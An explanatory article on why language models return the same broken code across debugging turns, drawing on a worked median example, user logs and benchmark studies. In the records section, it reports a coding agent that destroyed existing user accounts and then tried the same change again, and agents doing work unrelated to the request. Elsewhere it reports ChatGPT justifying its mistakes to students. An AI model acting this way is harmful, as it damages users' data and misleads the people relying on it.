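# Repetition loops in multi-turn debugging: why language models return the same broken code, and what breaks the cycle

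## What a repetition loop in debugging looks like

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write code on request and revise it when a user reports that it fails. Sometimes the model describes a fix but returns the same program that just failed, then does so again after the next complaint. A repetition loop is a run of debugging turns (messages from the user or the model) in which the model keeps returning code that has already failed, or code that fails in the same way. Programmers have other names for it, such as "rehash loop". Stellman's *Understanding the Rehash Loop* describes answers that seem to need only one more small change, but that change never fixes them.

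### One function, five answers

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list, and the model writes this:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    return s[n // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the element at position `n // 2`, where the double slash divides and rounds down. Python counts positions from zero, so the function correctly returns the middle value for a list of odd length. The list [1, 2, 3, 4] has two middle values, and the median is their mean, 2.5, but the function returns the upper one. The user reports that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` gives 3 and should give 2.5. This report and the model's reply make up one debugging exchange.

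In an exact repeat, the model returns the same broken code, and it can do so while confidently explaining what was wrong. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) includes a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reported a misplaced `break` statement and then offered a replacement identical to the original lines.

The user pastes in the failure a second time and gets something that at least looks new:

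```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    count = len(ordered)
    return ordered[count // 2]
```

The new version is a near-copy with only the names changed, so the function still gives 3. Stellman says such copies usually have different variable names, reordered operations and maybe a comment or two, but fail exactly as before.

After a third complaint, the model changes the last line to `return s[(n - 1) // 2]`. This time the output changes. The index is now 1 instead of 2, so the function returns 2, the lower middle value, which is as far below the right answer as 3 was above it. When the user reports this result, the model goes back to `s[n // 2]`. The exchange is now an alternating loop, in which the model moves between two or more failed variants.

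Alternation of this kind turns up in real records. In another of the cases that Wang-Lin and colleagues print, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed a length calculation from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, and on the next pass changed it back, each time with a plausible argument about which character `l` pointed to. The model saw only the current program on each pass and had no record of the earlier edit. (Repair without memory has its own mathematics of cycles and fixed points.)

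The correct last line of the median function is

```python
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

This averages the two middle values of a list with an even number of values. When the number is odd, the two positions are the same, so the average is the middle value. Each half of the fix had already appeared in the conversation as a failed answer.

### What the model reads before each answer

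A chat model does not remember the conversation from one response to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as independent and stateless, so the developer continues a conversation by appending the model's previous output to the next input. Anthropic's *Context windows* likewise describes each turn's input as the new message plus all the previous history, including the model's responses.

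In the median example, the input for the fifth answer contains the original request, four faulty programs and four complaints. Three of the four programs take the element at `n // 2`. The model generates its next answer as a continuation of that text.

Some services now store the history on their own servers so that the developer sends only the new message, but the model's input still includes the history. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stored conversation as input again. On recent Claude models, the history by default also includes the model's earlier "thinking", the working it writes before an answer, so the reasoning that led to a faulty program can return to the model's input along with the program.

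Long conversations can reach the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in and produce at once. Chat interfaces may then drop the oldest messages, and Anthropic offers "compaction", which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. A five-answer exchange about a median is far below the limit on current models, which is a million tokens for many Claude models. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* also notes that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude, since a developer can write them. Experimenters do this to plant errors in a conversation and observe what follows.

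The user's complaint about [1, 2, 3, 4] is a hand-made version of execution feedback, meaning whatever running the code produces, such as error messages and failed tests, when someone passes it back to the model. Automated systems do this without a person. In the procedure of *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), a program runs the model's code against tests in a sealed-off environment and, if the code fails, captures the error type and the traceback (Python's report of where execution stopped). The next prompt contains the problem, the previous code and the error message. As a formula,

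$$c_i = M(p, c_{i-1}, e_{i-1}),$$

where $M$ is the model, $p$ the problem, $c_{i-1}$ the last attempt and $e_{i-1}$ the error it produced. The cycle runs for up to four repairs after the first attempt.

This prompt includes only the latest failure. *Keep the Conversation Going* (2023) describes a repair system that gives the model the initial prompt and all previous exchanges, including failed patches, in the hope that it will avoid similar mistakes. When the conversation reaches a maximum length, the system starts over from the initial prompt. If that maximum is set to one, the system keeps no history and sends the same prompt every time.

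Feedback also differs in how much information it gives the model. "That's wrong" reports only that the code failed. The user with the median function supplied the failing input, the actual output and the expected output. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) counts this as genuine execution feedback and tests it separately from a bare failure notice. But the user's complaint doesn't locate the fault. The function never crashes, so there is no traceback to its last line, and the model has to work backwards from the incorrect output, 3.

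### Temperature

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks. Temperature controls how random the pick is. Real Python, a tutorial site, gives the arithmetic: divide each score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, token $i$ has probability

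$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the model has just written `return s[` and only two tokens could come next, `n` with a score of 3 and an opening bracket with a score of 1 (both scores are invented). At temperature 1, the model writes `n`, which leads back to the faulty line, about 88% of the time. The figure is 98% at temperature 0.5 and about 73% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

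Greedy decoding can itself cause repetition loops, which matters when counting them. It always chooses the likeliest token, so the same input should produce the same output. When Verma was preparing an experiment, his greedy retries came back byte for byte identical, so he moved the retries to temperature 0.8 before running it. An exact repeat at temperature zero is therefore almost no evidence about debugging if the prompt hasn't changed. In the median conversation, however, each turn adds a complaint to the prompt, so an exact repeat means that the old program is still the likeliest continuation despite the complaint. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that, in practice, commercial services give varying outputs even at temperature zero.

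*The Programmer's Assistant* (2023) describes a coding assistant with a retry feature that removed the model's last response from its input and asked again at a higher temperature. Users can no longer raise the temperature on several current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless reasoning is switched off, and reasoning cannot be switched off on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

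### When two programs count as the same

The number of repeats in a conversation depends on what counts as a repeat, and researchers use quite different rules. The table compares each answer in the example with the first. "Same structure" means the code is identical once comments are removed and names are changed consistently. "Same test results" means both answers pass and fail the same tests. The two tests here are [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 3, 4]. The similarity score is twice the number of characters that match in order, divided by the combined length of the two programs.

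| Answer | Value returned | Result for [1, 2, 3, 4] | Same text | Same structure | Same test results | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `s[n // 2]` | 3 | | | | |
| 2 | `s[n // 2]` | 3 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| 3 | `ordered[count // 2]` | 3 | no | yes | yes | 0.75 |
| 4 | `s[(n - 1) // 2]` | 2 | no | no | yes | 0.96 |
| 5 | `s[n // 2]` | 3 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| Correct fix | `(s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2` | 2.5 | no | no | no | 0.85 |

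The strictest rule counts an answer as a repeat only if its text is identical to an earlier answer's. This under-counts, because renaming one variable hides a repeat. The count also depends on which earlier answers the researcher checks. Comparing each answer only with the previous one finds a single repeat in this conversation and misses the alternating loop, because answer 5 matches answers 1 and 2 but not answer 4. Wang-Lin and colleagues catch the loop by comparing each answer with every earlier program. The rule can also over-count, though more rarely, because returning the same program is correct if the program was right and the user's test was wrong.

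Comparing the structure of the code catches repeats that only rename variables. It still misses some repeats, since the model could write `sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]` on one line, which has a different structure but the same fault. If the comparison replaces every variable name with the same placeholder, it also counts some real repairs as repeats, such as changing `xs[n // 2]`, which indexes the unsorted list, to `s[n // 2]`, which indexes the sorted one.

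Comparing test results reveals faults that persist however much the code is rewritten, but it is also the method most likely to over-count repeats. Answers 1 and 4 both pass on [1, 2, 3] and fail on [1, 2, 3, 4], so this method would count the only substantive change in the conversation as a repeat. Comparing their actual outputs, 3 and 2, would distinguish them. *A-ProS* (2026), a study of automated competitive programming, uses an even looser rule. It counts a repeat whenever the judging system returns the same type of verdict as it did for the preceding attempt, so two unrelated programs that each earn "wrong answer" would look like a loop. Test results can also lead to under-counting when a flaky test or a time limit gives the same program two different results.

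Similarity scores give odd results on small programs. Verma uses this kind of score and treats consecutive attempts above 0.95 as near-identical. In the median example, that threshold counts the switch to the lower middle value (0.96) as near-identical but not the pure renaming (0.75). The correct fix also resembles the original more closely than the renamed copy does. The over-counting gets worse in longer programs, because a correct one-line repair to a 200-line file scores above 0.99. The score can still be used to compare conditions, since the same distortions apply to each, but a single percentage of "near-identical" retries is hard to read as a rate of loops.

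The four retries contain one repeat if a repeat means text identical to the previous answer, two if it means text identical to any earlier answer, three if it means the same structure, and four if it means the same test results. The stage of the work also matters. *Studying and Understanding the Effectiveness and Failures of Conversational LLM-Based Repair* (2025) reports that 65% of the patches from one stage of a repair system were duplicates, but that stage generates "plausible" patches, meaning ones that pass the available tests, so the figure is a poor guide to how often failed code comes back. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) avoids the need for a counting rule by measuring how far a record of the failure in the prompt shifts the model's probabilities between the correct program and the failed one.

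### Two things that are easily mistaken for a loop

Each answer in a repetition loop can be tidy, complete and, taken alone, reasonable. This distinguishes the loop from what researchers call degeneration, in which a language model sometimes repeats a phrase endlessly inside a single answer and never properly finishes it. Wang-Lin and colleagues show a degenerate program that gives way to one comment about "the original code's" calculation, written over and over.

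In the other case, the model fixes the reported bug but breaks something else. Suppose it had answered the first complaint with `(s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2` for every list. That gives 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4], as the user wanted, but 1.5 for [1, 2, 3], which used to work. The user now has a different failure to complain about. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) reports that, on real Python bugs, 11 of the 71 retries that fixed the target bug with the earlier attempt in view broke another test.

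A regression and a loop can feel alike to the user. In *Failing Faster*, a developer's account of building software with Claude, pragdave recalls going round a loop in which A breaks B and B breaks A. If the model responds to the complaint about [1, 2, 3] by restoring `s[n // 2]`, it has returned code that already failed, and the regression has become an alternating loop. To tell the two apart, the user has to run the full set of tests on every version.

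### Two explanations

One explanation for a repetition loop is that failed code in the conversation history makes the model more likely to write the same code again. This would account for the opening scene of *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), in which a user gives up on a chat full of failed fixes and gets a working fix after starting a new one. The other explanation is that the model cannot find the bug and would fail in any conversation. This fits the observation in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) that models stalled after about two repair passes, kept making similar edits in the same places, and did no better when given more room to reason.

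## Reports and records from people who debug with models

Andrew Stellman, who introduced the term "rehash loop" in a series for the technical publisher O'Reilly, calls it one of the most common failures in AI-assisted development, though he gives no count. He recognises a loop when new code fails in exactly the same way as the old, the same errors come back, or the developer has already dismissed the same answer several times. Loops are easy to miss at first because rewording a request and adding detail normally works, and small differences between answers look like progress.

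Stellman thinks the model loops because it is missing context, such as a constraint, an example or a goal that nobody spelled out, and keeps rearranging what it has. He advises developers to stop adjusting the prompt and look for the missing piece by reading documentation, asking the model what assumptions it is making, or describing the loop to a different AI and asking what further context would help. This seems right for a lot of real debugging, where the bug depends on a file or a server setting that the model has never seen. It wouldn't explain a loop like the median example, where the user's report included everything the model needed. Taken strictly, it also implies that a new conversation with the same information would get stuck, although Stellman thinks a new chat with a different AI can help. He puts part of the blame on a context window of a few thousand tokens, which is an outdated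 figure.

### Loops on record

In March 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, posted *Repeated-response failure in Cursor assistant conversation* on the company's forum. Codex, the OpenAI model the user had selected, had given substantially the same answer up to ten times, although the user had asked for different formats, told it to stop repeating itself, and asked it to reread the chat and notice the pattern. The complaint is about planning rather than broken code, but it is unusually well documented because a Cursor employee looked up the requests.

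The staff member found that the model had received and answered every message without errors. They blamed the length of the conversation, 33 messages, and added that complaints about repetition can accidentally reinforce it. They gave the usual vendor advice to start a new chat. The user objected that the chat was new and had fewer than 20 entries (the two may have been counting different things), and that earlier chats with over a hundred had not looped. The staff member then agreed that a loop in a short chat "shouldn't happen". The user also said that Codex had worked well until the week before, so a change to the model or the product could be responsible. Neither of the two main explanations covers that possibility.

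Logs of coding agents, models that edit files and run commands themselves, contain cases closer to debugging. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent kept modifying the wrong animation parameter despite the user's corrections. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more damaging case. A developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent changed the configuration of the app's user accounts in a way that destroyed existing data. The developer complained furiously, in capital letters, so the model had the crucial fact in its conversation history. Yet in the next message the developer complained that the agent's latest changes would have deleted the accounts again, and the agent admitted that it had just tried to modify the same configuration.

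Some of what users call loops involves no repeated code. *Vibe Coding Failure Patterns and Solutions* (Kim and Yegge, 2025), a field guide for programmers, lists "context amnesia", in which the model repeats the same mistakes after corrections, separately from the "debug loop spiral", in which it keeps adding logging instead of fixing the cause. In the spiral, the program changes on every turn, so a text comparison would find no repeats, but the user is just as stuck. Kim and Yegge rate the spiral as the more serious of the two and suggest setting a limit on debugging attempts in advance.

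### What people do when a fix fails again

Much of the research on real use concerns "vibe coding", which means building software by prompting a model and paying little attention to the code. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) studied YouTube and Twitch recordings of developers working this way. One developer copied error messages from the browser into the assistant's chat and added "Please fix it". Developers also read the code, tested their own ideas about the fault, and occasionally switched to another model.

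Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, watched 19 students build a budgeting app in an hour with Replit, a website that writes and runs programs from prompts. Nine were in an introductory course and ten in an advanced one. Of the 377 prompts they wrote, 230 (61%) were for debugging. Four students could not fix their bugs by prompting and restarted the whole project. Three did so mainly to simplify their request, and the fourth kept the original prompt but asked for a different web framework. All four changed the request as well as starting over, so a better result would not show which change had helped.

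Among the same students, an average of 29% of an introductory student's prompts gave little or no new information, such as "it's still not working", compared with 8% of an advanced student's. If Stellman is right about missing context, the introductory students should have run into more loops. Geng and colleagues did not count loops, so their data can't show whether this happened.

*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), a classroom study, gives some support to the view that the model simply can't find the bug. Students worked with GPT-3.5, which in most cases could not solve one of the set problems even when they asked it to fix its answer. Some kept requesting new code anyway, which the study describes as "coercing" the model, and one student's timeline shows prompts and submissions alternating faster and faster. ChatGPT often apologised before trying again and occasionally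 justified its mistakes, which may have increased the students' trust. Different students had the same trouble in separate conversations, which suggests the problem was too hard for GPT-3.5 regardless of what any one conversation contained. Current models are far stronger, so the same problem would probably not produce a loop today.

Surveys and reviews cover more people but depend on what those people choose to report. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) sorted 132 descriptions of vibe coding from blogs and other informal sources. Of these, 64% were about instant success, 13% about repeated struggles with prompts, and 11% about breakdown or abandonment. These percentages reflect what people wrote about, and the bias could run either way, since enthusiasts post their successes but an hour of failed fixes is easier to remember than a bug fixed on the second try. In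 the survey *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), participants at every level of experience agreed that re-prompting is a common part of the work, and reported moderate levels of abandoning tasks when the code became too messy or buggy.

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review, gives a higher figure, with 57% of its sources mentioning a cycle of prompting, running the result and pasting errors back. This cycle is the normal way of working and includes all the debugging that succeeds, so the 57% is not a failure rate.

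### How often users report a failed fix

Logged conversations don't depend on memory, but the available log studies mostly classify what users say or have another model judge the conversation. None compares the code in one answer with the code in earlier answers, so they don't directly measure how often failed code comes back. Measured repeat rates come from benchmarks.

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a rate. The study covers 11,579 chat sessions with the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot, from 899 developers who had saved their chats in public code repositories. GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, labelled each of the 74,998 user messages by purpose. It marked 24% as reports of a failure and 3.76% as "error persistence", meaning the user said an earlier fix had not worked. So roughly one failure report in six concerned a failed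 fix. Error persistence accounted for 4.21% of user messages in sessions with at least four of them and 1.06% in shorter sessions.

These messages also come in runs. The study measures this with "lift", the probability of one kind of message following another, divided by its usual probability:

$$\text{lift}(i \to j) = \frac{P(j \mid i)}{P(j)}.$$

The lift for one error-persistence message following another was 5.19. Given the base rate of 3.76%, users who report a failed fix report another failure in their next message perhaps 20% of the time. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the study splits the weight of messages that have several labels. Many users are therefore stuck for more than one turn, but it is unclear from this figure whether the model returned the same code each time or a new wrong idea.

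It could also understate how often users are stuck. When a user pastes in the same traceback without comment, the message may be labeled only "log paste". A quarter of log-paste runs lasted more than one message, and the longest lasted 13. The saved chats don't consistently record when a user regenerates an answer, and they can't record when a user silently gives up or fixes the code by hand.

When developers began a new session in the same project, the lift for error persistence dropped from 5.19 to 1.19. *Programming by Chat* interprets the wider pattern as developers using session breaks to refresh the context while continuing the same task. The opening message of a new chat would probably describe the bug from scratch, and the classifier would then label it as a symptom rather than a failed fix, so the drop doesn't show that the new session fixed the bug.

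*SWE-chat*, which collects almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 repositories, reports a much larger number. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts in its sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. "Pushback" includes failure reports such as "same error, try again", but also rejected work and changes of mind about what to build, so the figure is far too broad to measure how often loops occur. A model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human judges on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

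Baumann and colleagues had a model rate each session's success out of 100 and instructed it to mark down an agent for "retrying a failed approach without changing strategy". They included this in the overall score but did not report a separate count of such retries. They also read the 50 lowest-rated sessions themselves and found that the most common problems were users interrupting before the agent had delivered anything and agents doing work unrelated to the request. Repetition may be rarer than those failures, or it may be common in sessions missing from the dataset, because the logging tool saves a session only when the user commits some work. If 10% of all sessions were missing and had failed completely, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9.

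### Categories that come close to a loop

One log study does have a category for loops. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reproduces their definition of a "death spiral" as a conversation in which the user keeps asking or correcting and the model keeps producing the same or similar output. Potts and Sudhof call death spirals infrequent.

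That is weak evidence about debugging. The sample covers every topic, and in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so those conversations could not contain a loop. The study also focuses on failures that users don't openly complain about. Potts and Sudhof classified any conversation with a plainly visible failure as a visible failure, even if it also fitted a category such as the death spiral. A user who reports the same broken program five times is complaining openly, so many debugging loops would be left out of the count. Their follow-up with newer models used single-message conversations, so it could not test for loops.

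Studies of the coding conversations in such collections measure things other than repetition. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 378 multi-turn conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A model that read the conversations but did not run the code classified 128 of 207 requests to fix a bug (62%) as not followed, against 52% of all requests. In conversations of more than four turns, 27% of the failures fell in the last fifth of the conversation and 16% in the first fifth. This may not mean that long conversations make models worse, because users whose bugs get fixed tend to leave, so the late turns contain a larger share of hard bugs. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025), which covers 587,568 conversations from WildChat, found that undefined variables became more common as conversations went on. The larger share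 of hard bugs could also explain this, and an undefined variable that first appears in the sixth answer is a new fault rather than a repeated one.

### What the logs reveal about causes

Tang, Chen and colleagues tried to identify the causes of failures as well as count them. They combined 14,789 sessions from the source used for *Programming by Chat* with 5,785 from *SWE-chat*, so the three studies overlap heavily and are not independent evidence. A model extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent's work. None of the study's seven main categories is a repeated fix. Faulty code accounted for 18% of episodes. When two consecutive sessions both contained some problem, faulty code was 1.61 times as likely in the second if it had appeared in the first. Starting a new session evidently did not always end the trouble, although the second fault may have been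 a different bug.

Only 4% of all episodes were attributed to "context loss", where the agent failed to carry earlier decisions forward. This category doesn't cover the opposite problem, in which the model sees its earlier failed code and copies it. For faulty code, the most common recorded cause was "cannot determine", at just under half. A log contains only one conversation and its outcome, so readers can't tell from it what the model would have written without the failed answers.

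## Benchmark counts of repeated programs

A benchmark (a fixed set of programming problems with tests) lets researchers send the same bug to a model many times and compare every program it returns. Few researchers make that comparison. Most repair studies report how many problems a model has solved by each attempt, which shows when progress stops but not whether the model is then repeating itself.

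### ChatRepair and the hope of fewer repeats

Researchers first fed failed fixes back to language models partly to prevent repetition. Earlier repair tools sent the same prompt repeatedly and tested each patch (proposed code change) the model returned. Because the prompt did not include earlier patches, many patches duplicated ones that had already failed. In *Conversational Automated Program Repair*, Xia and Zhang (2023) proposed adding failed patches and their test results to the prompt, expecting the model to avoid repeating them. Later that year, they built ChatRepair with the same aim and described it in *Keep the Conversation Going*.

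Xia and Zhang also warned that a long record of failures could make the model repeat earlier patches or get stuck on one way of writing the function, so they limited the number of turns before the system started over. On QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms that mostly have one-line bugs, the number of successful patches peaked at three or four turns and then fell, with small models losing the most; ChatRepair starts over after three turns.

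Neither paper counts repeats, so the claim that conversation prevents them was only an expectation. Both papers do count fixed bugs, and the first lets us separate the effect of showing the model its failed patches from the effect of showing it test details. It tried five models on 30 Python bugs, for 150 combinations of model and bug. Resampling from one prompt produced a patch that passed the tests in 116 of them. A conversation that included the failed patches and the details of a failing test raised this to 125. When the conversation included the failed patches but only a bare statement that they were wrong, the total was 109. The test details seem to account for the whole gain, and showing earlier failures may even have lowered the total slightly, although differences this small could be chance.

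The evidence from ChatRepair is more favourable to conversation. ChatRepair fixed 114 bugs in the older part of Defects4J, a collection of real faults from open-source Java projects, while the same model fixed 80 without a conversation. That baseline also lacked the information about the failing test, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. In a better comparison, on 80 one-line bugs, Xia and Zhang gave every version the failing test in its first prompt and varied the maximum length of the conversation. The version with no history produced the fewest passing patches.

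Two years later, Aolin Chen and colleagues rebuilt ChatRepair with GPT-3.5 for *Studying and Understanding the Effectiveness and Failures of Conversational LLM-Based Repair* and got a different result. On 53 Defects4J bugs, with 24 model calls allowed for each, the conversational method fixed 18. Independent resampling, in which each attempt is made without information from the others, fixed 23. The difference could easily be chance, so this is better evidence that the conversation did not help than that it did harm.

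The rebuilt system also produced the 65% of duplicates mentioned earlier, which were copies of passing patches and so do not count as a repetition loop. They still weaken the hope behind the design. At that stage ChatRepair lists the passing patches in the prompt and asks for an alternative, and the model mostly returned copies anyway. (A one-line bug may have only a handful of sensible fixes, which would push the figure up.)

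### When the diagnosis is wrong

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to explain each bug, then read 249 of its explanations to see whether they identified the faulty lines and the reason for the failure. GPT-3.5 almost never fixed a bug it had explained wrongly, producing a correct patch in 1 of 130 cases. When the explanation was partly right, the patch was correct in 3 of 53 cases. When the explanation was fully correct, the patch was correct in 25 of 66 cases according to the paper's text, although the rows of its table add up to 35.

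They then went through 210 failed repairs, some of which failed for more than one reason. In 66% of them the model had misunderstood the cause of the failure, in 27% it did not know what the program was supposed to do, and in 15% it failed to find some piece of code that the fix needed. All of these explanations and failures came from versions of the tool without a conversation, so earlier wrong answers in the history cannot have caused them. At least for GPT-3.5 on real Java bugs, failing to find the fault was common even when no loop could have started.

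Some of the failures also fit Stellman's idea that the model is missing context. The prompt contained the faulty method but not the rest of the project. GPT-3.5 fixed 11 of the 15 bugs whose official repair used only built-in Java features or code from that method, but 17 of the 38 whose official repair used code from elsewhere. More turns would not have given the model that code unless an error message mentioned it.

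### The same wrong program for ten attempts

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) provides the most direct count of repetition loops. It covers GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Python and Java, on four benchmarks that range from short exercises to the competition problems of APPS-Comp. The models tried to refine programs that had failed, using either a critique alone or a critique and the full history of their refinements.

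The models never fixed many of the failing programs. They repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts in about 38% of these cases with critique only, and in about 49% with the full history. Both percentages leave out the programs that the models fixed, so the share of all debugging runs that end this way is lower. They also leave out alternating loops.

The 38% is evidence against the explanation that a history of failed attempts causes the repetition, because it arose without such a history. A single faulty program in the prompt may still be enough for the model to copy. The model may also repeat itself because its prompt barely changes. If the prompt holds only the latest program and a critique of it, a model that returns the same program will get much the same prompt next time, and is likely to give the same answer.

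A full history removes that mechanical cause, since the prompt gets longer with every failure. Yet repeats rose by 11 percentage points, when they should have become rarer if models used the record as Xia and Zhang hoped. Taken at face value, the history accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the loops in the second condition, and the rest would have happened anyway. This estimate is approximate because the programs that failed to recover were not exactly the same in both conditions.

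Adding the history increased repetition but made no clear difference overall to how often programs recovered (p > 0.35). This suggests that in most of the additional loops, the model would otherwise have written a series of different wrong programs. The exception was APPS-Comp, where the history lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points, so some programs for hard problems would probably have recovered without it.

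### A 36-fold difference between tasks

In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, the models wrote five initial programs for each task, which helps show whether a model could solve the task at all. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover when at least one of the model's five programs for that task was correct as when all five were wrong. For example, if a model writes the median function five times, and four versions return the upper middle value but the fifth is correct, the four failures are in the group more likely to recover.

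Recovery correlated much more strongly with the model's success on the task across its initial programs (0.71) than with the share of tests the failing program had passed (0.31). A program that fails most of its tests can therefore be a better candidate for repair than one that fails a single test out of a hundred, if the model usually solves the first program's task and never solves the second's.

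This is strong evidence that inability explains most failures to recover. It also limits what a fresh start could achieve. A new attempt has a reasonable chance of passing if one of five independent attempts passed, but would usually fail if all five failed.

It is weaker evidence about the loops themselves, because the 38% and 49% combine tasks the model solved in another sample with tasks it never solved. When a model repeats a wrong program on a task it solved in another sample, something about that run is preventing it from succeeding, but when it never solves the task, it may repeat itself over ten turns only because it lacks the ability. Separate counts of repeats for each kind of task would be much more informative.

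The study also found that 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed over ten attempts came at the first attempt. After that attempt, the programs that would eventually recover passed a share of tests 46 percentage points higher than those that would not. A developer with a set of tests could treat a first fix that passes no more tests than the original program as a rough sign that the next nine attempts are less likely to succeed.

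### How quickly repair stops working

Studies that do not count repeats find the same early gains. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) tested several repair tools with three inexpensive models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini, for up to ten repairs. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four repairs, and almost none came after the fifth to seventh.

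How much later repairs helped depended more on the tool than on the model. In a plain chat that imitated a person asking for fixes, the fourth repair raised the number of completed tasks by an average of 12.7% over the third. With the tool OpenCodeInterpreter, the second repair added less than 1%. Models that started at very different levels with the same tool tended to level off at about the same point.

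Kiecker and colleagues ran OpenCodeInterpreter in two versions, one that included the tests in the first prompt and one that revealed test results only after a failure. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6% in the first version and almost tenfold in the second. This difference helps explain why the first repair matters so much. Much of the apparent debugging success came from the model learning what the tests required. Later repairs reveal less new information, so progress could slow even if the model never copied its earlier answers.

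### Recoveries on later attempts

Some models recover after several failures. Johin Arimbur's *How Many Tries Does It Take?* reports how many attempts each of seven models needed to solve each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. The table gives the totals across all seven models.

| Repair | Programs still failing before it | Fixed by it | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | 78 | 34% |
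| Second | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| Third | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| Fourth | 114 | 4 | 4% |

The third repair was almost as effective as the second for the programs that were still failing. Altogether, 20 of the 119 successful repairs came at the third or fourth try. These runs were probably not repeating themselves beforehand. The models worked at temperature zero and saw only their latest program and its error, so an exact repeat would have recreated the same prompt and should have led to the same answer again. (The "should" matters, because Llama 3.3 70B's success rate on first attempts varied between 81.1% and 84.1% across runs with identical prompts.)

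Counting repeats by error type alone can make continued attempts at a repair look like a loop, as one of the late recoveries shows. On one problem, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong results three times in a row, then produced a correct program on its third repair. The three wrong results would count as two repeats. On another problem, Llama 4 Maverick went from a wrong result to an undefined name, then to two more wrong results and a timeout. It never solved the problem, but the changing errors mean it was not stuck on one program.

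On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of failures from undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of failures in which the program ran and gave the wrong result. The error message for an undefined name nearly states the fix, but after a wrong result the model has to work out which line is responsible, as in the median example.

Arimbur also compared repair with resampling for four of the models, allowing up to five attempts with each method. Resampling solved more problems for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%). The two methods tied for Qwen3 32B, and repair was ahead by 2.4 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 3.6 for Llama 4 Scout. These results look like the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found with GPT-3.5, but differences in set-up could explain this. Arimbur's models were newer, and the repair prompt included one failed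 program instead of a growing history. Resampling used no error messages and ran at temperature 0.8 instead of zero, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing an earlier failure.

Some late recoveries may have come from cleaner formatting rather than debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for 28 of the 119 repairs in the table, and its low score on first attempts came partly from reasoning text that interfered with the software that extracts the code from an answer. HumanEval is also an easy benchmark by current standards. On 50 harder competition problems, repair still helped all four models that Arimbur tried, but none solved more than 16%.

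### Reasoning models over ten attempts

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against an early ceiling. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, with two that answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. Each model got up to ten attempts at each of 32 problems from the programming site LeetCode, with all its previous solutions and their results in the prompt.

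The reasoning models kept solving more problems with more attempts, while the other two models often levelled off after one or two attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 problems in Python in a single attempt, but solved 68.8% of them within ten. That rise exaggerates the value of feedback, because Zhang and Kothari chose the problems that models had failed most often in the single-attempt test. Ten independent attempts would also have solved some of them, and the study does not include that comparison.

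The contrast between the models is more convincing, since all four faced the same problems. Zhang and Kothari count an error as fixed if the next program passes more test cases than the last. In Python, DeepSeek-R1 fixed 60% of its errors by this measure and o4-mini fixed 52%. The two direct-answer models fixed fewer, 29% for DeepSeek-V3 and 24% for GPT-4.1 mini, so more than 70% of their revisions passed no more tests than before. Those revisions would include exact repeats and near-copies as well as new programs that were just as bad or worse, but the study does not separate them.

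Steady improvement was evidently possible here with a full history, which is evidence against the idea that failed code in the conversation generally traps a model. The history may still have done some harm. All four models had it, so this experiment can't show whether the reasoning models would have done better without it.

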